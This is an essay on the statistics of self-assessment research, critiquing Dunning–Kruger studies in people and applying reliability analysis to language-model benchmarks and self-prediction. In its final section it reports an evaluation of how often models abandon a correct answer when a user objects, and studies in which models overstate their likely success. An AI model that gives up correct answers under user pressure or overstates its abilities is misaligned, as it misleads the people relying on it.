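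According to Hofer and colleagues, Gignac and Zajenkowski advise researchers to accept a Dunning–Kruger effect only if both tests are significant. This rule makes a real effect easy to miss. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting its sign of the effect and the tests are independent, both will succeed only 64% of the time.

The two signs also need not occur together. A person who knows little about her skill may guess wildly or guess close to the average. If people make the most accurate estimates they can, the estimates of those with an insight of 0.6 scatter around their own line by 0.48 standard deviations of true skill. For those with an insight of 0.3, the scatter is only 0.29, because most of them give similar, cautious estimates. Less insight among less skilled people would then produce a flatter line with narrower scatter.

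### A model of people judging their own answers

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, built this kind of caution into a model. They imagine a test-taker who begins with some belief about her ability. She judges whether each of her answers is right, and then uses these judgements to revise her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. Her chance of answering a question with five options correctly is:

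Chance correct = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The 0.2 allows for lucky guesses. She misjudges whether an answer is right with probability ε, so the chance that she believes an answer is right is:

Chance of believing it right = (1 − ε) × chance correct + ε × (1 − chance correct)

A student whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly, and a student whose ability is 2 units higher has a 90% chance. If ε is 0, they will believe that about 60% and 90% of their answers are right, so each learns a lot about her level. If ε is 0.4, they will believe that about 52% and 58% are right. This evidence hardly distinguishes a strong student from an average one, so both will stay close to what they believed before the test.

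Low scorers who start with an average opinion of themselves will therefore overestimate their scores even if ε is the same for everyone. Jansen and colleagues compared this version of the model with one in which ε falls as scores rise, as the Dunning–Kruger explanation implies. They gave the logic and grammar questions from Kruger and Dunning, or the closest available versions, to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks.

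| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimate after the test | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best-fitting ε if it is the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best-fitting ε if it varies, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| Reduction in squared error when ε varies | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The version with a varying ε fitted significantly better in both studies, and a curve fitted both sets of data better than a straight line. Jansen and colleagues conclude that low performers are less able to tell whether their answers are correct. When they averaged the same data within quartiles, the two versions looked almost the same, which is why they needed so many people and a separate average for each score.

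This is the best evidence that the relationship is curved, but the curve is slight. The squared term explains only about 1% of the variance in self-assessments for grammar and 1.5% for logic. Even the better version of the model is typically off by nearly 4 questions when predicting a person's estimate, so people with the same score differ in their self-assessments far more than the curve can explain.

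The cause of the bend is less certain. Participants estimated only their total scores, so Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from the shape of the curve instead of measuring how well people judged each answer. They also obtained similar curves by varying how firmly people hold their earlier beliefs. Low scorers might therefore be as good as anyone at spotting mistakes but slower to change their minds. The estimates of ε are also surprisingly high. They imply that even people with perfect scores would misjudge about a third of their answers, and a value of 0.5 means judging no better than chance. These estimates may reflect careless self-assessments and luck on the test as well as poor judgement.

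Guessing could produce some of the bend too. Jansen and colleagues use the observed score as their best approximation of ability. People who guess throughout may score 2, 4 or 6 out of 20 even though they all have the same true score. Their self-assessments would be similar even if they judged themselves as well as everyone else, so the line would be flat at the bottom. Jansen and colleagues removed people who failed a check on the instructions or finished within five minutes, but some people who try hard still have to guess.

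### How the limits of a scale change the shape

People can't estimate a score below 0 or above the maximum, and this alone can bend the line relating estimated to actual scores. The simplest version of Magnus and Peresetsky's model cuts off predictions at 0 and 100. They estimate that students' random errors have a standard deviation of 12.5 points at every grade. The table shows what the model implies for students with low grades, given this estimate.

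| Grade | Average prediction | Slope of the line at that grade | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 0.79 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 20.3 | 0.95 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 1.00 | 12.5 |

The slope equals the share of predictions that fall within the scale. At a grade of 0, the scale cuts off half of them, so the line is only half as steep as in the middle. A researcher who tested only for a bend could conclude that the weakest students had less insight, although everyone's errors came from the same distribution. Narrower scatter near the limit is a sign of this mistake, because wild guessing would widen the scatter. On an easy exam, most students would be near the upper limit, so the line would flatten at the top and could hide a real bend at the bottom.

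A student's score also limits how many mistakes she can overlook. Replication Index points out that a student who gets everything right can't overestimate her score and can only doubt correct answers. Suppose every student has a 50% chance of overlooking each mistake and never doubts a correct answer. A student who scores 8 out of 20 then estimates 14 on average, and one who scores 18 estimates 19. The standard deviation of their estimates is 1.7 questions for the weaker student and 0.7 for the stronger one, because the weaker student has 12 mistakes to notice or overlook instead of 2. The Glejser correlation would be negative in such a class, even though everyone spots mistakes equally well.

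### Hard tasks and the accuracy of top performers

Some researchers compare accuracy more directly, by measuring how far the best and worst performers' self-estimates are from their actual positions. Whether the best performers are more accurate then depends on how hard the task is. *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (Burson, Larrick and Klayman, 2006) compared people's estimated and actual percentile ranks on 12 tasks in three studies. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers were about equally accurate. On harder ones, the best performers were *less* accurate than the worst. The Dunning–Kruger explanation does not predict this reversal, but Burson and colleagues explain it with the noise-plus-bias account, because self-ratings generally shift downwards on hard tasks.

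Later data show the same reversal. In Lebuda and colleagues' studies, people tended to think their ideas were less creative than other people's. When they compared themselves with others after the task, the bottom quarter overestimated its percentile by about 25 points, while the top quarter underestimated its own by about 37. Hofer and colleagues' participants estimated their numerical IQ at 103 on average, but they averaged 113 on the test. The bottom quarter was about right, and the other three quarters rated themselves too low.

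A general shift like this doesn't affect the two tests of shape, because adding the same number to everyone's self-assessment moves the line up or down without changing its bend or the scatter around it, unless the shift pushes people's ratings against a limit of the scale.

Ehrlinger and colleagues wrote their 2008 paper partly in answer to Burson and colleagues. They argue that poor performers overrate themselves even in real settings, such as the psychology exam and the debate tournament, and even when they are paid for accuracy. They also combined data from several studies and concluded that poor performers ranked themselves too high because they failed to see their own errors, not because they misjudged their peers.

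The second point is a good reply to any account based only on comparisons with others, since the weakest psychology students overestimated their raw exam scores too. But a test's difficulty may also affect estimates of raw scores. Jansen and colleagues' participants overestimated their scores by an average of 1.4 questions on the logic test and 2.3 on the grammar test, which they found easier. The psychology students as a whole also overestimated their scores, so we can't tell from their exam which group would have been more accurate on a harder one.

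### What an unreliable test does to the tests of shape

If luck is equally large at every skill level and true scores follow a normal curve, an unreliable test makes a real bend in the line harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. Measurement error multiplies the slope of the line by the reliability, R, and the bend, c, by R². The share of variance that the bend explains falls to R² times what it would be on a perfect test. With a reliability of 0.5, the bend explains a quarter as much, and a researcher needs about four times as many people to find it.

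Lebuda and colleagues' creativity scores had alphas of 0.53 in the first study and 0.69 in the second, partly because they were based on only two or three tasks. A bend in the relationship between self-assessed and actual creativity would therefore have explained about 28% as much variance as with perfect measures in the first study, and 48% as much in the second.

An unreliable test also makes uneven scatter harder to see. Low scorers include some skilled people who had bad luck, which makes the two ends of the plot more alike, and luck adds some scatter across the whole plot. If reliability and average insight were both 0.5, a Glejser correlation of −0.10 would shrink to about −0.06. Lebuda and colleagues calculate that a study needs more than 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, it would need about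 2,100.

An unreliable test can also create a bend when luck affects some scores more than others, as it often does. Suppose self-assessments rise by half a point for every point of true score, at every level. One more point on the test might mean 0.8 more points of true score among strong students, but only 0.4 among weak students, who guess more. Self-assessments would then rise by 0.4 per test point at the top and 0.2 at the bottom, and the line would bend just as the Dunning–Kruger explanation predicts. A test too easy to distinguish among strong students would have the opposite effect and could cancel a real bend. Lebuda and colleagues acknowledge that lower reliability at the extremes could imitate part of the effect.

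A study that finds no bend therefore needs to report how large a bend it could have detected. The next table gives each smaller study's approximate chance of detecting a bend as strong as those in Jansen and colleagues' data.

| Study | People | Bend as in the grammar data | Bend as in the logic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gignac and Zajenkowski | 929 | 85% | 97% |
| Lebuda and colleagues, first study | 425 | 53% | 74% |
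| Lebuda and colleagues, second study | 317 | 42% | 62% |
| Hofer and colleagues | 281 | 38% | 57% |

These chances assume tests about as reliable as the grammar and logic tests, whose reliabilities are roughly 0.65 and 0.7 by Harvill's rule of thumb. The actual chance for the first creativity study was lower. Gignac and Zajenkowski's straight line is therefore real evidence against a bend of this size in people's judgements of their intelligence, but the smaller studies could easily have missed one.

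The same is true of scatter. Hofer and colleagues' correlation for general intelligence, −0.06, is almost the same as Gignac and Zajenkowski's −0.05, but its 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.06. At the lower end of that interval, residuals would be more than 50% larger in the bottom quarter than in the top, compared with about 25% for Gignac and Zajenkowski's larger study.

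## What a study must report before its findings can be interpreted

Several earlier calculations began with rough guesses because researchers had not reported a test's reliability, the spread of its scores or the correlation itself. Readers who have these figures can often work out what a result means, even if the researchers drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Published reporting standards

*Journal Article Reporting Standards for Quantitative Research in Psychology* (Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) sets out a version of the American Psychological Association's standards for what a journal article should contain. Under these standards, researchers should report the reliability of the scores they analysed, in their own sample, "if possible". This means agreement between raters for subjective ratings, retest correlations for studies that follow people over time, and internal consistency,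 such as alpha, for scales with several items. Researchers who quote a reliability from another sample, such as one in a test manual, should describe the people in that sample. They should also report their sample size, precision and any exclusions.

A study of self-assessment can meet these standards and still be hard to interpret. If students estimate their score once, with a single number, none of the three kinds of reliability applies. The guidance on reliability also doesn't mention confidence intervals, which matter because small samples give imprecise estimates. If 50 people take two versions of a test and their scores correlate 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68. The ceiling that the test's reliability puts on the correlation with self-assessments could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.83.

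### A minimum for studies of self-assessment

| What to report | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the test and of the self-assessments in the study's own sample, with the method and a confidence interval | That people don't know their own skill, when the test could not rank them |
| Number of questions, mean and spread of both measures, and the share of people near the top or bottom of the scale | That low scorers have less insight, when the end of the scale flattened their answers |
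| The exact question people answered about themselves, and whether they answered before or after the test | That people overrate their skill, when they misjudged their classmates or one day's luck |
| A scatterplot with one dot per person, and the correlation across people | That everyone is moderately inaccurate, when most are accurate and a few are far off |
| The highest correlation that the two reliabilities allow | That a correlation of 0.3 shows poor insight, when the ceiling was 0.4 |
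| A second measure of the same skill | That low scorers are overconfident, when they had bad luck |
| Sample size, exclusions, and an interval for the main result | That there is no difference between groups, when the study was too small to find one |

A single exam can provide both measures of skill. A researcher can sort people by their scores on the odd-numbered questions, then compare their self-assessments with their scores on the even-numbered ones. She must still correct for luck in the scores used for sorting, as she would with two exams, and luck affects these scores more because each half is shorter than the whole test.

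Researchers can also publish their data, which lets readers calculate most of what an article omits. Nuhfer and colleagues published the science literacy scores and self-ratings of their 1,154 participants.

### The noise benchmark

Readers can also use these figures to simulate how the study would have turned out if insight had been the same at every level of skill. The simulation requires the test's reliability (R), the correlation between self-assessments and scores (r), and the mean and standard deviation of each measure.

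1. Give each simulated person a true score. True scores have the same mean as the real test scores, and a standard deviation of √R times theirs.
2. Add a random error with a standard deviation of √(1 − R) times that of the real scores. The result is the observed score.
3. Start each self-assessment at the real average. For every point by which the person's true score exceeds the mean, add b points, where b = r × (spread of self-assessments / spread of scores) / R. Then add a random number whose standard deviation is √(1 − r²/R) times the spread of the real self-assessments.
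4. Round both numbers and cut them off at the ends of the scale, as in the real study. Exclude the same kinds of people, and calculate the same statistics.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times with the real sample size. The middle 95% of the results shows what equal insight could produce. Then do it again with R at each end of its confidence interval.

Insight is equal in this simulation because b and the size of the random part are the same for everyone. The random part combines real misjudgement with day-to-day variation in people's answers, and the reliability of the self-assessments shows how much each contributes. If r² is larger than R, the third step is impossible, and either the estimate of R is too low or people noticed some of their luck.

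Because the simulation copies the means, spreads and correlation of the real data, it will reproduce the Dunning–Kruger pattern whenever the real data contain it, apart from small effects of rounding and the scale's limits. The benchmark is useful instead for results that these summary figures don't determine, such as a bend in the line or wider scatter among low scorers.

### A survey of 2,022 Germans

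Gabriel and Bitsch (2026), in *Do opinion leaders know more?*, asked a representative sample of German adults whether nine statements about agriculture were true or false. After each answer, people rated their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. On average they got 64% right and were 70% confident. Gabriel and Bitsch subtracted each person's share of correct answers from that person's average confidence and found that 51.7% were overconfident by more than 5 points. Overconfidence correlated −0.779 with knowledge, which they interpret as a sign that people who know less are more prone to overconfidence.

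They report the sample size, the wording of the statements, the share of correct answers for each, and the correlation between confidence and knowledge, which was only 0.068. They give no reliability for the nine statements, but readers can calculate one from the published figures. The variances of the nine answers add up to 1.92. The standard deviation of the total scores was 14.8 percentage points, or 1.33 statements, so their variance was 1.77. The formula for alpha then gives:

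9/8 × (1 − 1.92/1.77) = about −0.09

Reliability can't be negative, but alpha can, and here it means that people who got one statement right were, on average, slightly less likely to get another right. Other figures in the article imply a slightly larger spread of about 15.6 points, which would raise alpha to about 0.03. Some people may also tend to answer "true" whatever the statement. That would help them on the four true statements and hurt them on the five false ones, which lowers alpha and could hide some real differences in knowledge. Even so, the test seems to have barely distinguished people who knew more from those who knew less.

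When reliability is near zero, the noise benchmark can be calculated by hand. Suppose everyone knows the same amount, so each person has a 43% chance of getting the first statement right, a 67% chance on the second, and so on. Suppose also that confidence is unrelated to score. The published correlations imply that average confidence has a standard deviation of about 12 points. The table compares this imaginary survey with the real one, assuming that overconfidence is normally distributed.

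| Result | Benchmark | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 15.4 points | 14.8 points |
| Correlation of confidence with score | 0 | 0.07 |
| Correlation of overconfidence with score | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| Overconfident by more than 5 points | 53% | 51.7% |
| Within 5 points | 19% | 19.7% |
| Underconfident by more than 5 points | 28% | 28.6% |

A population with no differences in knowledge would have produced almost the same results, so the strong correlation of −0.78 doesn't show that less knowledgeable people are more overconfident. Only the correlation between confidence and score differs slightly from what such a population would produce. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.11, so confidence was probably slightly related to accuracy.

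The division into overconfident and well-calibrated people has another problem. With nine statements, scores move in steps of 11 points, but people count as well calibrated only if their average confidence is within 5 points of their score. Someone who guesses every answer and accurately reports 50% confidence each time can therefore never count as well calibrated. They will score either 44% or less and count as overconfident, or 56% or more and count as underconfident.

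The average overconfidence of 6 points depends on the choice of statements but not on the test's reliability, because luck cancels out over 2,022 people. People were overconfident by 16 to 26 points on three difficult false statements and slightly underconfident, on average, on the other six. Treating the nine as a random sample of possible statements gives a 95% interval for average overconfidence that runs from about 4 points of underconfidence to 16 points of overconfidence. Surveying more people would not narrow that interval much.

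Gabriel and Bitsch mainly compare 404 people who see themselves as opinion leaders on food and farming with 404 who mostly listen to others. The leaders were more confident (77% compared with 64%) but got about the same share of statements right (64% compared with 63%). With groups this large, this is good evidence that opinion leaders are more confident without being more accurate about these statements. It is weak evidence that they know no more about agriculture, because a test that barely detects differences in knowledge would miss such a difference. About 9% of the sample worked in agriculture or a related field, and their scores would be a useful check. If they did no better than everyone else, the statements probably don't measure agricultural knowledge well.

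The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers could make this check. They could also test whether people were more confident in the answers they got right than in those they got wrong, which would measure self-knowledge better than a total out of nine.

### First-semester medical students

*Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students* (Knof, Berndt and Shiozawa, 2024) reports on 426 students in Tübingen who took a six-minute oral anatomy exam, marked from 0 to 15. Before the results came out, the students wrote down the mark they would have given themselves. The abstract reports a correlation of −0.59 between actual score and self-assessment and describes it as reflecting the Dunning–Kruger effect.

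If that were right, better students would have given themselves lower marks. But the results section shows that −0.59 is the correlation between the exam score and the *difference* between self-assessment and score. Knof and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two measures themselves, but it follows from their standard deviations, which were 2.95 for scores, 2.55 for self-assessments and 2.59 for the difference:

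r = (2.95² + 2.55² − 2.59²) / (2 × 2.95 × 2.55) = 0.56

This is nearly twice the average in the large reviews, so the students judged their own skill comparatively accurately. A reviewer who copied the figure from the abstract into a meta-analysis would record a strong negative correlation instead of a fairly strong positive one.

The −0.59 adds no further information, because any data with the same spreads and a correlation of 0.56 would give about −0.58, whether or not weak students have less insight. If scores followed a normal curve, the benchmark also predicts that the bottom quarter would overestimate its marks by about 1.7 points on average and the top quarter would underestimate by about 2.2. Knof and colleagues don't report averages by quarter, so these predictions can't be checked against their results.

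They also give no reliability for the exam. A six-minute exam allows few questions, and a student's mark may depend on the topic and the examiner. If the reliability was 0.6, insight was about 0.73. If it was 0.32, the result would fit students who knew their level perfectly. These estimates assume that the students didn't notice their good or bad luck, but they may well have, for instance from the examiner's reactions. In that case, 0.56 would overstate how well they knew their general level.

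Knof and colleagues report that they excluded students who failed, because these students learned of their failure immediately and could no longer judge themselves independently. They also note that the top of the scale leaves good students little room to overestimate themselves. The exclusion removes the students whom the Dunning–Kruger explanation is mainly about, so the study can show only how well passing students judged themselves on one exam.

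Its conclusion about gender doesn't follow from its figures either. Knof and colleagues write that women tend to overestimate their performance and men to underestimate it. But in their table, 36.9% of women overestimated their mark and 43.5% underestimated it, so underestimation was more common among women too. Among men, 31.7% overestimated, about 5 points fewer than among women. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

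### Language models that answer programming questions

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) applies the same comparison to six language models, which answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. For each model and language, the researchers subtracted the share of correct answers from the model's confidence. The graphs show more overconfidence in languages where the models did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog, and the weaker models were more overconfident overall. The researchers conclude that code models have a bias like the one in humans.

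The number of questions per language ranges from 90 to 1,000. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 5 points for the shortest set and 1.6 for the longest. For most languages, this error is therefore a smaller problem than flat self-assessments. If a model's stated confidence were 80% in every language, it would be 40 points overconfident where it scored 40% and slightly underconfident where it scored 85%. The larger gap in difficult languages would not show that its self-assessment was worse there, because its confidence hardly followed its accuracy in any language.

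One of the two confidence measures almost guarantees the pattern. To measure relative confidence, the researchers showed a model two questions at a time and asked which it was more confident about answering. They converted these choices into ratings, as chess organisations do with game results, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The ratings show which questions a model finds easier, but not its estimate of how many it will get right. If the ratings are spread evenly around the middle, every model's average will be about 0.5. A model that gets 40% right will then look overconfident and one that gets 80% right will look underconfident, whatever their estimates of their own accuracy.

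The published correlations are even harder to interpret. They relate performance to "AC − RC", apparently absolute confidence minus relative confidence, although overestimation should be confidence minus actual performance. The correlations are also positive, which the researchers take to mean that overestimation is higher where performance is better, the opposite of what their graphs show. The results for languages and for models are identical, including the p-values, one of which is below 0.00000002. A rank correlation across six models can't have a two-sided p-value below about 0.003, because six models can be ranked in only 720 orders.

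In another analysis, the researchers treated repeated answers from the same model as separate participants and reported that the effect was strongest there. These participants all have the same true score, so any differences between their scores are due to chance, and chance alone can produce the pattern.

The graphs support a practical warning that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy in languages it handles badly. To learn whether weaker models have less insight, readers would need the correlation between confidence and accuracy for each model, along with the spread and reliability of both measures.

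### Reliability when the test-taker is a language model

In a class of students, reliability describes differences between students. A researcher studying language models has to decide what takes the students' place. It could be a set of models, a set of programming languages that one model answers questions about, or a set of questions. The researcher must also decide which other differences count as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, divides the variance in scores into a part for what the researcher wants to compare and separate parts for prompts, models and repeated runs.

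Variation between repeated runs is the easiest source of error to measure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark for using particle physics software, ran ten model set-ups five times each. Scores ranged from 60% to 81%, and the standard deviation between runs of the same set-up averaged only 1.3 points, which suggests a retest reliability of about 0.97 for this group. Scores on small benchmarks vary more. *Jais 3* (2026) tested each version of an Arabic language model three times. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on a benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

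Changing a test's **wording** can affect scores far more than repeating the test unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when researchers repeated the same request and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction. The variance was therefore about 33 times as large with paraphrasing, so a retest with fixed wording would have made these models look much more reliable than they were.

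The balance also differs between models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens, and estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent. For Claude Opus 5, this payment had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeats, and differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the payments were presented together or separately. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, neither figure exceeded 0.002. Reliability measured on one model may therefore not hold for another.

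**The choice of questions** counts as error whenever a claim goes beyond the benchmark itself. HEPToolBench's main score is based on 28 tasks. If each were passed or failed, a model that passes 70% would have a standard error of almost 9 points across different sets of 28. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this error from the variation between runs. Repeating the same questions can't reveal the error from the choice of questions, and averaging the runs removes only the variation between them. A paired comparison, which compares two models question by question, reduces the error because neither model can benefit from an easier set. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a significant result if researchers use one run and an unpaired comparison. With a paired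 comparison averaged over many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Alpha, a familiar reliability statistic, can describe the wrong thing. For *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, researchers calculated alpha across repeated runs of a single model. A high value shows that the same questions are hard for that model each time, but not that the test can distinguish better models from worse ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar mistake with models that mark other models' answers. If one judge marks every answer with the same prompt, alpha describes the answers and the marking criteria. It can't show how reliable the judge is, because there is no second judge or prompt to compare it with.

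When a study's subjects are models, the sample size is the number of models, which is usually small. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), 20 models took six sets of tasks that test whether they can tell when they are right. The two halves of the battery correlated 0.51, which gives a reliability of 0.68 for the whole. With 20 models, the 95% interval for that reliability runs from about 0.16 to 0.87. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) covers only eight models, among which it counts about five separate training lineages. It reports an alpha of 0.56 and calls the instrument exploratory throughout.

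Repetition helps most with self-assessment. A researcher can ask a model to estimate its score again in a fresh session, where it has no access to its first answer, whereas a person would remember hers. The researcher can then directly measure the reliability of even a single global question. The model can also attempt each task many times, which gives a close estimate of its real chance of success.

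Test reliability matters when a study gives a model only one attempt at each task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks and then attempted them. All of them overestimated their overall success rate, and with so many tasks, luck can't explain that. The study also measured how often a model gave a higher prediction to a task it solved than to one it failed. A model can score well below 100% on this measure even if it knows its chances perfectly. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 20% chance for each of the rest, and predicts exactly that. With one attempt per task, it will score only about 80%, counting ties as half, because it sometimes fails the easier tasks and solves the harder ones. Repeated attempts at each task would show that its predictions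 were right.

In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs and then estimated how well these would do on hidden tests. They overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and often predicted about 80% even when they had done much worse. On one task, two models guessed around 70% and scored 7% and 14.5%. Luck explains little of errors that large. The estimates also correlated only weakly with the scores, but readers need to know the reliability of both before they can tell how much insight the models had into their own performance.

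In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report most of what is needed. They asked 12 models (counting some twice, with and without extra reasoning) to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. For each model and evaluation, they simulated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured behaviour, and left out cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank. They also checked that the models' predictions were consistent between two halves of the data.

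Models' predictions correlated 0.04 with their behaviour when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. With the exact questions, the median result was 27% of the highest correlation that the measures' reliability allowed, so unreliable measures can't explain most of the weakness in the correlation.

Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Those answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better than its answers about itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 rather than 0.24. The models' self-assessments therefore seem to reflect knowledge of how AI models usually behave, not specific knowledge of themselves. Researchers who study people could add a similar control by asking each student how a typical classmate would do on each question. If those answers predicted the student's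 results as well as her answers about herself did, her self-assessments would show only that she knows which questions are hard.
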